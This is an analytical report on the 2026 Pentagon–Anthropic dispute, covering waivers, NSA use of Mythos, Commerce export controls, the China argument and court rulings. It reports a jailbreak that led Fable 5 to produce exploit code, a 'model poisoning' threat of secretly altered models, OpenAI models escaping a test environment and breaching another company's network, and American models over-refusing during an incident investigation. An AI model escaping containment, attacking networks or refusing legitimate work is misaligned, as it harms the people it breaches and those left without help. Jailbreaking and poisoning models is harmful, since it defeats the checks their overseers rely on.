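In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that covered both suppliers and exceptions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not name Anthropic or the NSA. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The defense secretary and other agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the new policy. This also applies to subcontractors.

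Agency heads may also set up a waiver process. A waiver can last no more than a year and must be necessary for national security. Acceptable grounds include urgent operational needs, testing and evaluation, and sharing intelligence about threats. The agency must add safeguards and closer oversight, and its head must personally report each waiver in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

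Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* interpreted the waiver clause as allowing the NSA's use of Mythos. That is plausible, but the clause cannot explain how the NSA first got the model, because Axios had reported its use about two months earlier. At most, the clause allowed the NSA to keep using it.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question" that the memorandum came from the Anthropic dispute. He thought the government might use it to cancel Anthropic's contracts again if it lost in court. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thought that was very unlikely to succeed legally. She thought the memorandum addressed the government's wider problem of depending on single suppliers, and would have little effect unless officials wrote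 the new policy into individual contracts.

The waiver rules were in some ways looser than Davies' exemption. They allowed waivers for testing and evaluation, which might cover some of AFRL's work, and did not expressly limit waivers to cases where no alternative existed. But the memorandum also required agencies to end contracts with restrictive suppliers, including those in which the supplier was a subcontractor. An official reading it in July would have had more reason to enforce the removal order than to relax it.

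### Agreements with other AI companies

The Pentagon had also begun to reduce its dependence on Claude. On 1 May it announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on its classified networks. Dawn's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) listed them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier that is hard to replace.

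Only some of the seven companies offered a direct substitute for Claude. OpenAI and Google had models that could do similar work, but Nvidia is best known for chips and Amazon for cloud computing. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, described Reflection as an open-source AI startup. An agreement also did not mean a model was ready for use in Maven, and CSIS could not tell which of the new companies' models, if any, would become available there.

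The agreements still weaken the argument that the military had no choice. Michael admitted in the spring that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor", and said it would never be so again. In September he called relying on one vendor a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the Pentagon's only model might have fallen behind its rivals. He also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster. That contradicts what the contractors told Reuters in March, though the models had changed since then and Michael was defending his own policy.

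His argument against relying on one supplier is a good reason to add OpenAI and Google but not to remove Anthropic, since a department with four suppliers is less exposed than one with three. The case for removal depended on the dispute over contract terms and trust.

Smaller companies also benefited. Tyler Saltsman, the head of EdgeRunner AI, told The American Bazaar that his company had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract, which then came through within weeks of the Anthropic dispute. Another startup, Smack Technologies, reported growing military interest. Both companies gain from reporting military demand, but their accounts suggest that military buyers were looking for alternatives as well as waiting for Claude to return.

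### Whether this explains leniency toward research contractors

No source connects the Pentagon's or the NSA's reliance on Claude to leniency toward AFRL's contractors, and the evidence for inferring a link is weak. Letting a research company keep Claude would not have helped an analyst at Central Command or a security team at the NSA. Palantir's 2024 Maven contract was with an Army contracting office at Aberdeen Proving Ground, so AFRL's notice did not apply to it.

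The timing also counts against operational need as the reason for the reversal, since that need would have given officials more reason to relax the order in the spring than in the summer. The military needed Claude most in March, during the war with Iran, when it had no comparable model on its classified networks. That probably helps explain why Trump and Hegseth allowed six months for the phase-out. By August the Pentagon had signed up other suppliers and, by Michael's account, had moved Maven off Claude.

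The exemptions and waivers don't explain the rescission well either. Both required someone to justify a particular use of Claude and plan for its risks. A general message telling contractors to hold off would not have involved that case-by-case review.

The contractors' own dependence on Anthropic's products is a more plausible cause. *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review, 3 August 2026) described companies that relied on AI both to carry out government contracts and to run their own businesses. If AFRL's contractors were in that position, the laboratory faced research delays and requests for more money, whatever was happening in Iran or at the NSA. The contractors' reports on where they used Anthropic's products were due on 1 August. If those reports listed many uses, officials could have concluded that removal by 1 September was unrealistic, but nobody has reported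 what the contractors told AFRL.

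## The government's conflicting treatment of Mythos, April to July 2026

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the White House, several civilian agencies and the NSA wanted Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. The removal order depended on the claim that Anthropic was a security risk. If senior officials no longer acted as if that claim were true, the Air Force had less reason to press its contractors to remove the software.

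### What Mythos does

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose language model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", according to Engadget's *The NSA is reportedly using Anthropic's new model Mythos*. Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an intruder read data or take over a machine. A model that can find and repair these mistakes helps a network's owner, but it helps an attacker just as much, because the attacker can use any unrepaired mistake to break in.

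Anthropic therefore kept the model off general sale. It gave access to about 40 organizations but publicly named only 12. One of Axios' sources said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. The program, Project Glasswing, gave defenders a head start on attackers and later grew to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

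In June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official then told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood. The official said the NSA's red teams, who attack an organization's own systems to find weaknesses, had been using Mythos to test internal networks. This is the best available account of what the NSA did with the model.

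The NSA may also have had a practical reason to choose Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cited a New York Times report that intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos could run on older chips, which supposedly made it the only option for the NSA's classified networks in the short term.

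### White House talks and the Pentagon's refusal

The main steps between April and July came from the White House, the Commerce Department and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and AFRL.

| Date (2026) | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | White House | Discussed giving agencies access to Mythos Preview |
| By 19 April | NSA, part of the Defense Department | Used Mythos Preview |
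| Late April | White House | Drafted guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain designation |
| 1 May | Pentagon | Kept the designation and called Mythos a separate matter |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Commerce Department | Cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Commerce Department | Lifted the controls on both models |
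| 9 July | AFRL, part of the Defense Department | Told contractors to remove all Anthropic products |

Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let outsiders use Mythos. By mid-April, agencies were asking the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, whether they could use it. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), an administration official said the talks were progressing with the White House but not with the Department of War. The official thought the difference came from the agencies' work. The Department of Energy worries about attacks on the power grid, so a supplier's refusal to help with autonomous weapons does not affect that work. A second, more hostile official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" about hacking to win friends in government, but conceded that the tactics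 were working.

On 17 April, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon. President Trump told reporters he had "no idea" about the meeting. But the following Tuesday he said on CNBC that Anthropic was "shaping up" and that a deal with the Pentagon was possible, according to The Next Web's *Trump says Anthropic Pentagon deal is ‘possible’*.

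By the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt Mythos despite the designation. One source described it to Axios as a way to "save face and bring em back in". Officials were reading possible wording aloud with companies, including text that might reverse the budget office's instruction against using Anthropic. Axios could not establish whether the guidance would settle the Pentagon's dispute or only make things easier for the rest of the government. Its sources said that important Pentagon officials were "dug in" while others in the administration wanted a way out. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was still using Claude under the old contract terms, without the latest versions.

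Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said on CNBC on 1 May that the department still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Mythos a "separate national security moment" for the whole government. The department had to harden its networks because the model had capabilities "particular to finding cyber vulnerabilities and patching them", according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. Six days later he ruled out any reconciliation with the company, according to QOSHE's *Pentagon CTO rules out resolution with Anthropic* (2026).

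He explained the distinction more fully at a Politico security conference. Anthropic was "not going to be a vendor to the Department of War", he said, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. But he said the government would use Mythos "to find and patch your vulnerabilities", and would use OpenAI's competing model the same way. He put such work in "a different category" and expected Google and xAI to release similar models soon.

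Michael did not explain how the department could use a company's model without making the company a vendor. One way was Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The official who corrected Warner's account said the NSA's red teams had authority to use Mythos through that program. The NSA could therefore test its networks with Mythos while Michael said, truthfully in that narrow sense, that the Pentagon was not taking Anthropic on as a supplier.

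The New York Times reported that Wiles had personally approved Anthropic's continued work with the NSA and that the two sides were finalizing a contract. It barred the model from processing Americans' data and reportedly left out the "any lawful use" wording. The White House wanted to use it as a template for agreements with other companies. If the report is right, the White House was ready to accept a restriction much like one of the two that the Pentagon had rejected in February, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department. That would mean the disagreement was about contract terms as well as Anthropic's reliability.

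*Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) described reports in June that Anthropic's engineers were working directly with NSA officials, teaching them to use Mythos and building custom applications for offensive operations. It was unclear whether the NSA had used the model in a live operation. But an agency that believed Anthropic might sabotage its systems would have taken a great risk by inviting the company's engineers to help.

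### The Commerce Department's controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. According to Paganini (2026), in *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic‘s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and officials at his department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, helped draft it. Export controls govern which goods and technology may go abroad, but they can also treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the order covered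 Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular advanced AI model.

The order did not prohibit Americans from using either model. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company shut off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An Air Force contractor using an older version of Claude would therefore have noticed no change.

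The government feared that outsiders could jailbreak Fable 5, meaning get around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. These results come from the company's own testing of its product, but if they are correct, the jailbreak gave an attacker little that was not already available, and the emergency order was out of proportion to the finding.

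Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. Both concerns were about what other people might do with the models, so Commerce could hold them without believing that Anthropic would sabotage its customers.

The order also interfered with the government's own security work. Some NSA analysts learned on a Friday in June that they would lose Mythos, one person familiar with the matter told Defense One. A second person thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The Commerce Department had aimed the order at foreigners, and the NSA's loss was a side effect of Anthropic's shutdown. Cisco and the security firm Dragos told Bloomberg they had kept Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business, which also reported that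 the European Union's cybersecurity agency had lost its promised access.

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. In a second letter, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" in daily talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for its releases. The partners were more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, and their foreign employees could also use the model.

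On 30 June he removed the license requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. By then Anthropic had trained another filter, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

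Anthropic said it had worked over the previous ten weeks with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, Commerce and "relevant national security agencies". The last phrase could include the NSA, but Anthropic did not name the Pentagon's leadership. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026) later described the Pentagon's dispute with the company as separate from the one Lutnick had settled. Removing the export controls did not change the supply-chain designation or the contract clauses based on it.

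### Where the positions contradict each other

The think tank CEPA called it "a telling contradiction" that the NSA used Mythos while the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government treated Anthropic as a possible saboteur while officials wanted to use its most capable model on sensitive systems and keep the model from foreigners.

The conflicting treatment partly reflects an ordinary disagreement between agencies. The White House wanted access to a useful tool, Commerce wanted to control who else got it, and the Pentagon wanted a supplier that would accept its terms. Commerce did not have to share Michael's opinion of Anthropic, and its decision to trust the company with a release does not prove him wrong.

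The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to explain in this way, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. The government's argument in court made it harder still. By the summer the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it relied instead on "model poisoning", the danger that Anthropic would supply a new version it had secretly altered. Mythos was a new model from Anthropic, and a poisoned version could overlook a flaw that Anthropic wanted to leave open, or write a repair that created another. In August, Judge Rita Lin cited the government's talks about Mythos against it.

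### The case for treating Mythos separately

Export controls are about who else might obtain a technology and what they would do with it, while procurement is about whom the military can depend on. A government can therefore consistently consider a product valuable and its maker unreliable, and might reasonably refuse to rely on a difficult supplier while stopping it from selling a powerful tool to the government's rivals. The June controls did not show much confidence in Anthropic either, since Commerce imposed them because it doubted the company's safeguards.

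The two uses also require different amounts of trust. When Mythos reports a flaw, a security engineer can check that the flaw exists and test the repair before installing it. If Mythos misses one, the network is no worse off than before, as long as its owners keep looking by other means. Michael planned to run OpenAI's model as well, which might catch what Mythos missed. If Anthropic withdrew Mythos halfway through a test, the NSA would lose time, whereas people could die if Claude became unavailable during a missile attack, the case Michael kept returning to.

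The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, framed the dispute as a matter of trust when she defended the designation before the federal appeals court in Washington on 19 May. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas observed that AI changes so fast that the military must also consider the model it will need three months later. Unlike a red team that borrows a model for a few weeks, a command that builds its operations around a supplier has to trust the supplier's future decisions.

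This is a good defense of using Mythos for limited tests, but a less convincing one of the NSA's offensive work, where Anthropic's engineers were reportedly building applications that the agency might come to depend on. It also makes the breadth of the removal order hard to justify, because if NSA engineers could safely check the model's findings, engineers at a research contractor could too. AFRL's notice covered every Anthropic product, however the contractor used it. Some companies used Claude only to review their code or test its security, much as Michael wanted the government to use Mythos.

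An official could answer that the NSA had skills and supervision that a small contractor lacked. That difference would justify a narrower rule that set conditions on how contractors used Claude and checked its work, but not an order to remove the software from every contractor by the same date.

### What this could explain about August

The Mythos episode could have made officials less willing to enforce the order. An Air Force contracting officer who followed the news in June would have known that the White House was dealing with Anthropic and that a cabinet secretary had praised its cooperation. They might have doubted that the ban would last, as some federal staff already had in March, and hesitated to make contractors pay to replace software they might soon be allowed to use again. This is an inference, since no source reports that anyone in the Air Force reasoned this way.

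The order of events counts against Mythos as the cause of the reversal. AFRL sent its notice on 9 July, nine days after Commerce had lifted the controls. The NSA's use of Mythos, the White House talks and Michael's statements were all public by then, yet the laboratory still demanded removal by 1 September. If Mythos was the cause, something about it should have changed between the notice and the August message, but the known changes in its treatment all came before the notice.

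The return of Fable 5 made the ban slightly harder on contractors. From 1 July programmers could use Anthropic's strongest public model in Claude Code, so AFRL was asking its contractors to give up a better tool than they had in May. This repeats the argument about contractors' dependence on Anthropic, which would apply to any popular new model, whatever the government thought of Mythos.

Another difficulty is that Lutnick could decide who needed an export license but could not change an Air Force contract. The White House could have told Hegseth to relent, but in that case the department-wide order would normally have changed before the Air Force's. After Lin's ruling of 27 August, MeriTalk still gave 29 September as the deadline for defense offices and contractors to remove Anthropic's software. The department's leaders also had little reason to stop, since Michael had said in June that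 about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers was complete.

At most, then, officials who already wanted a delay could cite Mythos as another argument for one, since the government itself was using an Anthropic model on sensitive networks. That would help them defend telling contractors to wait, but it does not explain why one service decided to do so in August.

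## Competition with China as an argument against the ban

Critics of the ban also argued, independently of Mythos, that it would set the United States back in its competition with China to put AI to military use. In early 2026 Anthropic had the only advanced language model on the Pentagon's classified networks. To replace it, the military would have to rebuild software, test new models and retrain people who had learned to work with Claude. China would face no such interruption, so any delay would help it catch up or move ahead.

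Many critics also argued that the ban could hurt the American AI industry. If the government could cripple a company over a contract dispute, other companies might avoid military work and investors might hold back, leaving the country with fewer good models. This argument depends on what happened to Anthropic and its rivals, and the military one on how long the Pentagon needed to replace Claude.

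### The argument in March

Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* made the military case in early March, before Anthropic received the formal designation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that one of the biggest differences between the US and Chinese militaries was America's extensive operational experience, and that using AI in Venezuela and Iran had added to that lead. He thought the dispute could undermine some of the benefit if it made cutting-edge AI harder for the United States to get. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace was less worried. He expected some disruption but thought the technology was young enough that a comparable model would meet the military's needs.

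On 5 March, Feldstein nevertheless signed a letter of protest, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). The 35 signatories included Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and Whitten Peters, a former secretary of the Air Force. Retired officers, civil liberties advocates and the chief executive of the AI company Inflection also signed. The signatories told the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees that the country was in "an AI race it cannot afford to lose". They argued that blacklisting Anthropic and making contractors cut ties with it would weaken America's position, while "our adversaries are not similarly handicapped".

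Besides citing competition with China, they argued that the designation threatened free speech and that Congress had meant it for companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions support their reading of the law's purpose. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that those instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Because these objections don't depend on competition with China, Feldstein could oppose the designation and still think the military would manage without Claude.

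The signatories asked Congress to write rules for AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, to investigate the Pentagon's use of its powers against Anthropic, and to consider reserving such designations for foreign threats. Washington Technology's *Private sector, former military leaders urge Congress intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic dispute* (2026) also described the letter as a request for congressional action. The signatories did not ask the Pentagon to postpone the removal of Claude or to exempt research contractors.

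Industry groups had written the day before. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Google, Nvidia and Amazon, wanted the two sides to keep negotiating. According to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the Pentagon to "refine" its approach. It warned that the designation could undermine the administration's goal of American leadership. Microsoft, a business partner of Anthropic, later made a similar point in a court brief.

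In Congress, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the armed services and intelligence committees, called the designation "a gift to our adversaries", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Republicans were more cautious, although many had long opposed AI regulation, arguing that it would help China. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told NOTUS he wanted every American AI company, including Anthropic, "in our toolbox". Representative Rob Wittman said the country must not fall behind, but did not comment directly on Hegseth's decision. Senator Mike Rounds said he was waiting for a briefing. Wittman and Rounds both sat on committees that oversee the Pentagon, so their reluctance to criticize Hegseth made it easier for him to ignore the argument.

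### The Pentagon's version

Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, also cited competition with China but reached the opposite conclusion. On 26 February CBS News asked him why the Pentagon would not promise in writing not to use Claude for mass surveillance or for targeting decisions with no human involved. He cited existing law and policy, and said the Pentagon had to prepare for "what China is doing" and would never tell a company in writing that the Pentagon could not defend itself. CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* also quoted him as saying no company would remove software the department was using "until we have an alternative".

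Michael gave a more detailed example in the March podcast interview. The Pentagon wanted AI for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense program, which would put American weapons in space. In this version of his hypersonic missile scenario, a human operator has 90 seconds to respond and may not be able to pick out the target by eye. Michael considered an autonomous response low-risk because the weapon would be firing at an incoming missile in space. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said Anthropic had offered an exception for this case and another for drone swarms. He rejected case-by-case exceptions because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He wanted "a reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle".

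Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which introduced the "any lawful use" clause, also put speed first. The strategy was part of a push to outpace China even if safeguards were incomplete, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). Hegseth wrote that the department had to accept that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Amodei objected that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether having an imperfect autonomous weapon sooner would help the United States against China or endanger its own troops.

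Michael's case is strongest for uses like missile defense, where a commander would have no time to switch models after a refusal. It is much weaker for an Air Force research contractor that uses Claude to write test software, because the programmer can try another model or write the code by hand if Claude refuses a request. The emphasis on speed is also a reason not to make people give up a tool they already use well. Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security told Air Force Times (2026) that the change was "not just costly, it's a loss of productivity".

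Michael cited China to explain why the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of AI, but apparently not to justify calling Anthropic a security risk. The reasons the District Court quoted from his risk memo concern the company's conduct and the danger that it might tamper with its models, and none of them mentions China.

### Whether other American models could replace Claude

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael, but some still had to prepare their infrastructure for classified work. Removing Claude from classified networks in March would therefore have delayed the military, as the critics said. The Pentagon avoided much of that delay by continuing to use Claude while it brought in other models. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, told Bloomberg that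 month that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" (large language models).

The military claim weakened as the Pentagon signed agreements with other suppliers and, by Michael's account, moved Maven off Claude. In September, Vincent reported that the department was on track to finish moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. This is roughly what Feldstein had predicted. The change took months and caused some disruption, but it did not leave the military without advanced AI. The military may still have lost some quality or speed during the switch, and none of the critics estimated how much that would help China.

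Contractors doing unclassified work could buy other American models commercially from the beginning. Lockheed Martin said in March that it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any part of its work. A large contractor has reason to reassure the Pentagon, and switching would have been harder for a small laboratory that had built its software around Claude. But the time and money such a laboratory spent switching would help China only if the switch delayed research the Air Force needed, and the signatories of the March letter gave no examples of such a delay.

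The claim about industry was also hard to prove. Anthropic told the District Court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) explained that if such losses left Anthropic unable to operate, the country would have fewer companies making the most advanced models, and other companies could no longer build products on Claude.

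However, Anthropic's annualized revenue, an estimate based on current sales, rose from $14 billion in February to more than $30 billion in early April. The dispute also brought it publicity, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after the ban. Judge Lin suspended many of the government's measures on 26 March, so these figures do not show what would have happened if all of them had been enforced. But given this growth, removing Claude from some Air Force research contracts would probably not have seriously weakened the company.

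The ban did not stop other companies from working with the military either. Several made agreements for classified work within about two months, although the March signatories had warned that no "serious entrepreneur or investor" could build around such a market. The ban may have made those companies less willing to object to the Pentagon's terms. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the District Court that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" about the technology. That would harm debate about AI safety but would not necessarily slow the United States in a race with China.

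The alternatives also weaken the Pentagon's argument, because once commanders had several models, a refusal by Claude was less dangerous than it would have been in January, when Claude was the only model on classified networks. Competition with China was therefore a good reason to add suppliers, but by August it did little to support either the claim that the military needed Claude or the claim that every contractor had to remove it.

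### The June letter

Security experts used the argument against a different government action. On Sunday 14 June, two days after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the group, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, counted more than 30 signatories from industry and academia. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) had counted over 40 by that Sunday evening, with the letter still open for signatures. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than a hundred, including executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google.

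The letter's signatories asked the administration to lift its restrictions on the two models, writing that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders and "risked America's AI leadership without any real risk to justify it". Stamos told Axios that China was "using and stockpiling" software vulnerabilities, so the United States had to find and repair them as fast as possible. According to the letter, other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could reproduce the ability that had alarmed the government. If so, the order hindered defenders without denying China that ability, but defenders could also do some of the same work without Fable 5.

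The same reasoning could apply to an Air Force contractor that used Claude to look for flaws in its code, since the removal order would take away a tool that helped fix them. The signatories did not make that argument, and they addressed their request to Commerce and the White House rather than the Pentagon. Commerce had already done what the letter asked by the time AFRL sent its notice in July.

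### The senators' letter and the August reversal

In the known appeal closest in time to the reversal, a letter dated 3 August, Democratic senators Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models would push customers and allies toward Chinese ones (U.S. Senate, 2026). Many Chinese models were cheap and easy to deploy. As evidence, the senators wrote that one Chinese AI laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after Anthropic's models went offline in June. The timing alone does not show that the shutdown caused the rise.

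The senators' other example partly supports Michael. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network. According to the senators, the breached company had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too many requests. The refusals thus gave a Chinese competitor an advantage in an emergency. But the senators described this as a problem with leading American models generally, not just Anthropic's.

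The senators wrote to the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury and to senior White House officials, but not to Hegseth or the Air Force. They asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it decided to restrict access to advanced models. They did not mention the order to remove Claude from defense contracts, even though Gillibrand had attacked the designation behind it in March.

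The argument about competition with China had been public since March, but no known official statement, memo or news report links it to the August reversal. In the parts of its July notice that Breaking Defense quoted, AFRL gave only administrative reasons for its deadline. An Air Force official worried about China could have found reasons in this debate either to let contractors keep Claude or to make them remove it sooner. Trump's June memorandum, for example, called for faster military adoption of AI but also for ending contracts with restrictive suppliers.

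## The August reversal and the court rulings around it

Two explanations remain, the court cases and ordinary administration. The Air Force reportedly told contractors in August 2026 to hold off, but no known memo or official statement confirms that it did. Testing either explanation requires the message's exact date and wording, which are unknown, as are its sender and stated reason.

### What the dates reveal about the message

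Nothing shows whether the Air Force withdrew AFRL's July notice or the service-wide May order. It is also unclear whether the Air Force cancelled the removal of Claude or only postponed it, as "hold off" suggests.

Reporting was probably a minor issue by then. AFRL wanted its contractors' reports by Saturday 1 August, so companies should already have filed them before any message sent later in the month. If a contract contained the Section 4713 clause, the contract itself required the company to report any Claude found in the work, and a message about AFRL's deadline would not have ended that duty.

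The message probably did not lift the requirement for the whole department either, since MeriTalk was still giving 29 September as the deadline after 27 August. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) advised contractors on 3 September about what to do next and did not mention an Air Force reversal. The omission is only weak evidence that the order still applied elsewhere in the department, because the article was about a court ruling. But its readers would have wanted to know if the whole Air Force had publicly dropped its order, whereas a message to one laboratory's contractors could easily have gone unnoticed.

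Both of Anthropic's lawsuits were active that month, one in California and the other in Washington.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August | AFRL's deadline for contractors' reports |
| 3 August | Last supplemental briefs due in the Washington case |
| 19 August | Anthropic alerts the Washington court to further legal authorities |
| 26 August | The government responds |
| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin rules for Anthropic in California |
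| 28 August | Anthropic writes to the Washington court again |
| 1 September | AFRL's deadline for removing Claude |
| 29 September | The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude |

### Why two courts heard the dispute

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under Section 4713 to be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in a trial court, the federal district court in San Francisco. It also challenged Trump's and Hegseth's posts there.

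Each court could therefore rule on only one of the two designations. Lin could not cancel the Section 4713 designation even if she found the government's reasons worthless, and the D.C. Circuit could uphold it without deciding whether Hegseth's post was legal.

The split affected civilian agencies and defense contractors differently. Section 4713 can apply across the government, but Mayer Brown explained that Hegseth had used it only for Pentagon contracts. For a civilian agency that wanted Claude back, the main obstacle was Trump's order, which was being challenged in Lin's court. An Air Force contractor also had to consider the case in Washington.

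### The rulings of March and April

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends a government action while the case continues. To get one, a company has to show that it will probably win and that waiting for a final ruling would cause it serious harm. Lin found that Anthropic would probably win its claims on free speech, due process and administrative law. She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

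The government appealed, but on 27 April the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the case on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The injunction therefore remained in force through the spring and summer, including on 9 July, when AFRL sent its notice.

Anthropic had less success in Washington, where a panel of three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's summary, *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. Courts deciding such requests weigh the chance of success, the harm to the company, the harm to others and the public interest. The judges wrote that a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a major conflict. This reasoning did not settle whether the designation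 was lawful.

The panel did agree to hear the case quickly and scheduled arguments for 19 May. Kilpatrick saw "tension" between the panel's ruling and Lin's. The rulings did not strictly contradict each other, because they concerned different statutes and neither was final.

On 24 June the D.C. Circuit added a second Anthropic petition to the case and allowed more briefs, the last due on 3 August, after which the judges could rule at any time. Lin also had everything she needed to rule after a hearing in July, so for most of August the Air Force was waiting for two decisions that might change what it could demand of contractors.

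### Lin's judgment of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic in a 59-page summary judgment, a final ruling based on the written record without a trial. She gave three main grounds, and Lee and colleagues noted that each would have supported her order on its own. The first was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

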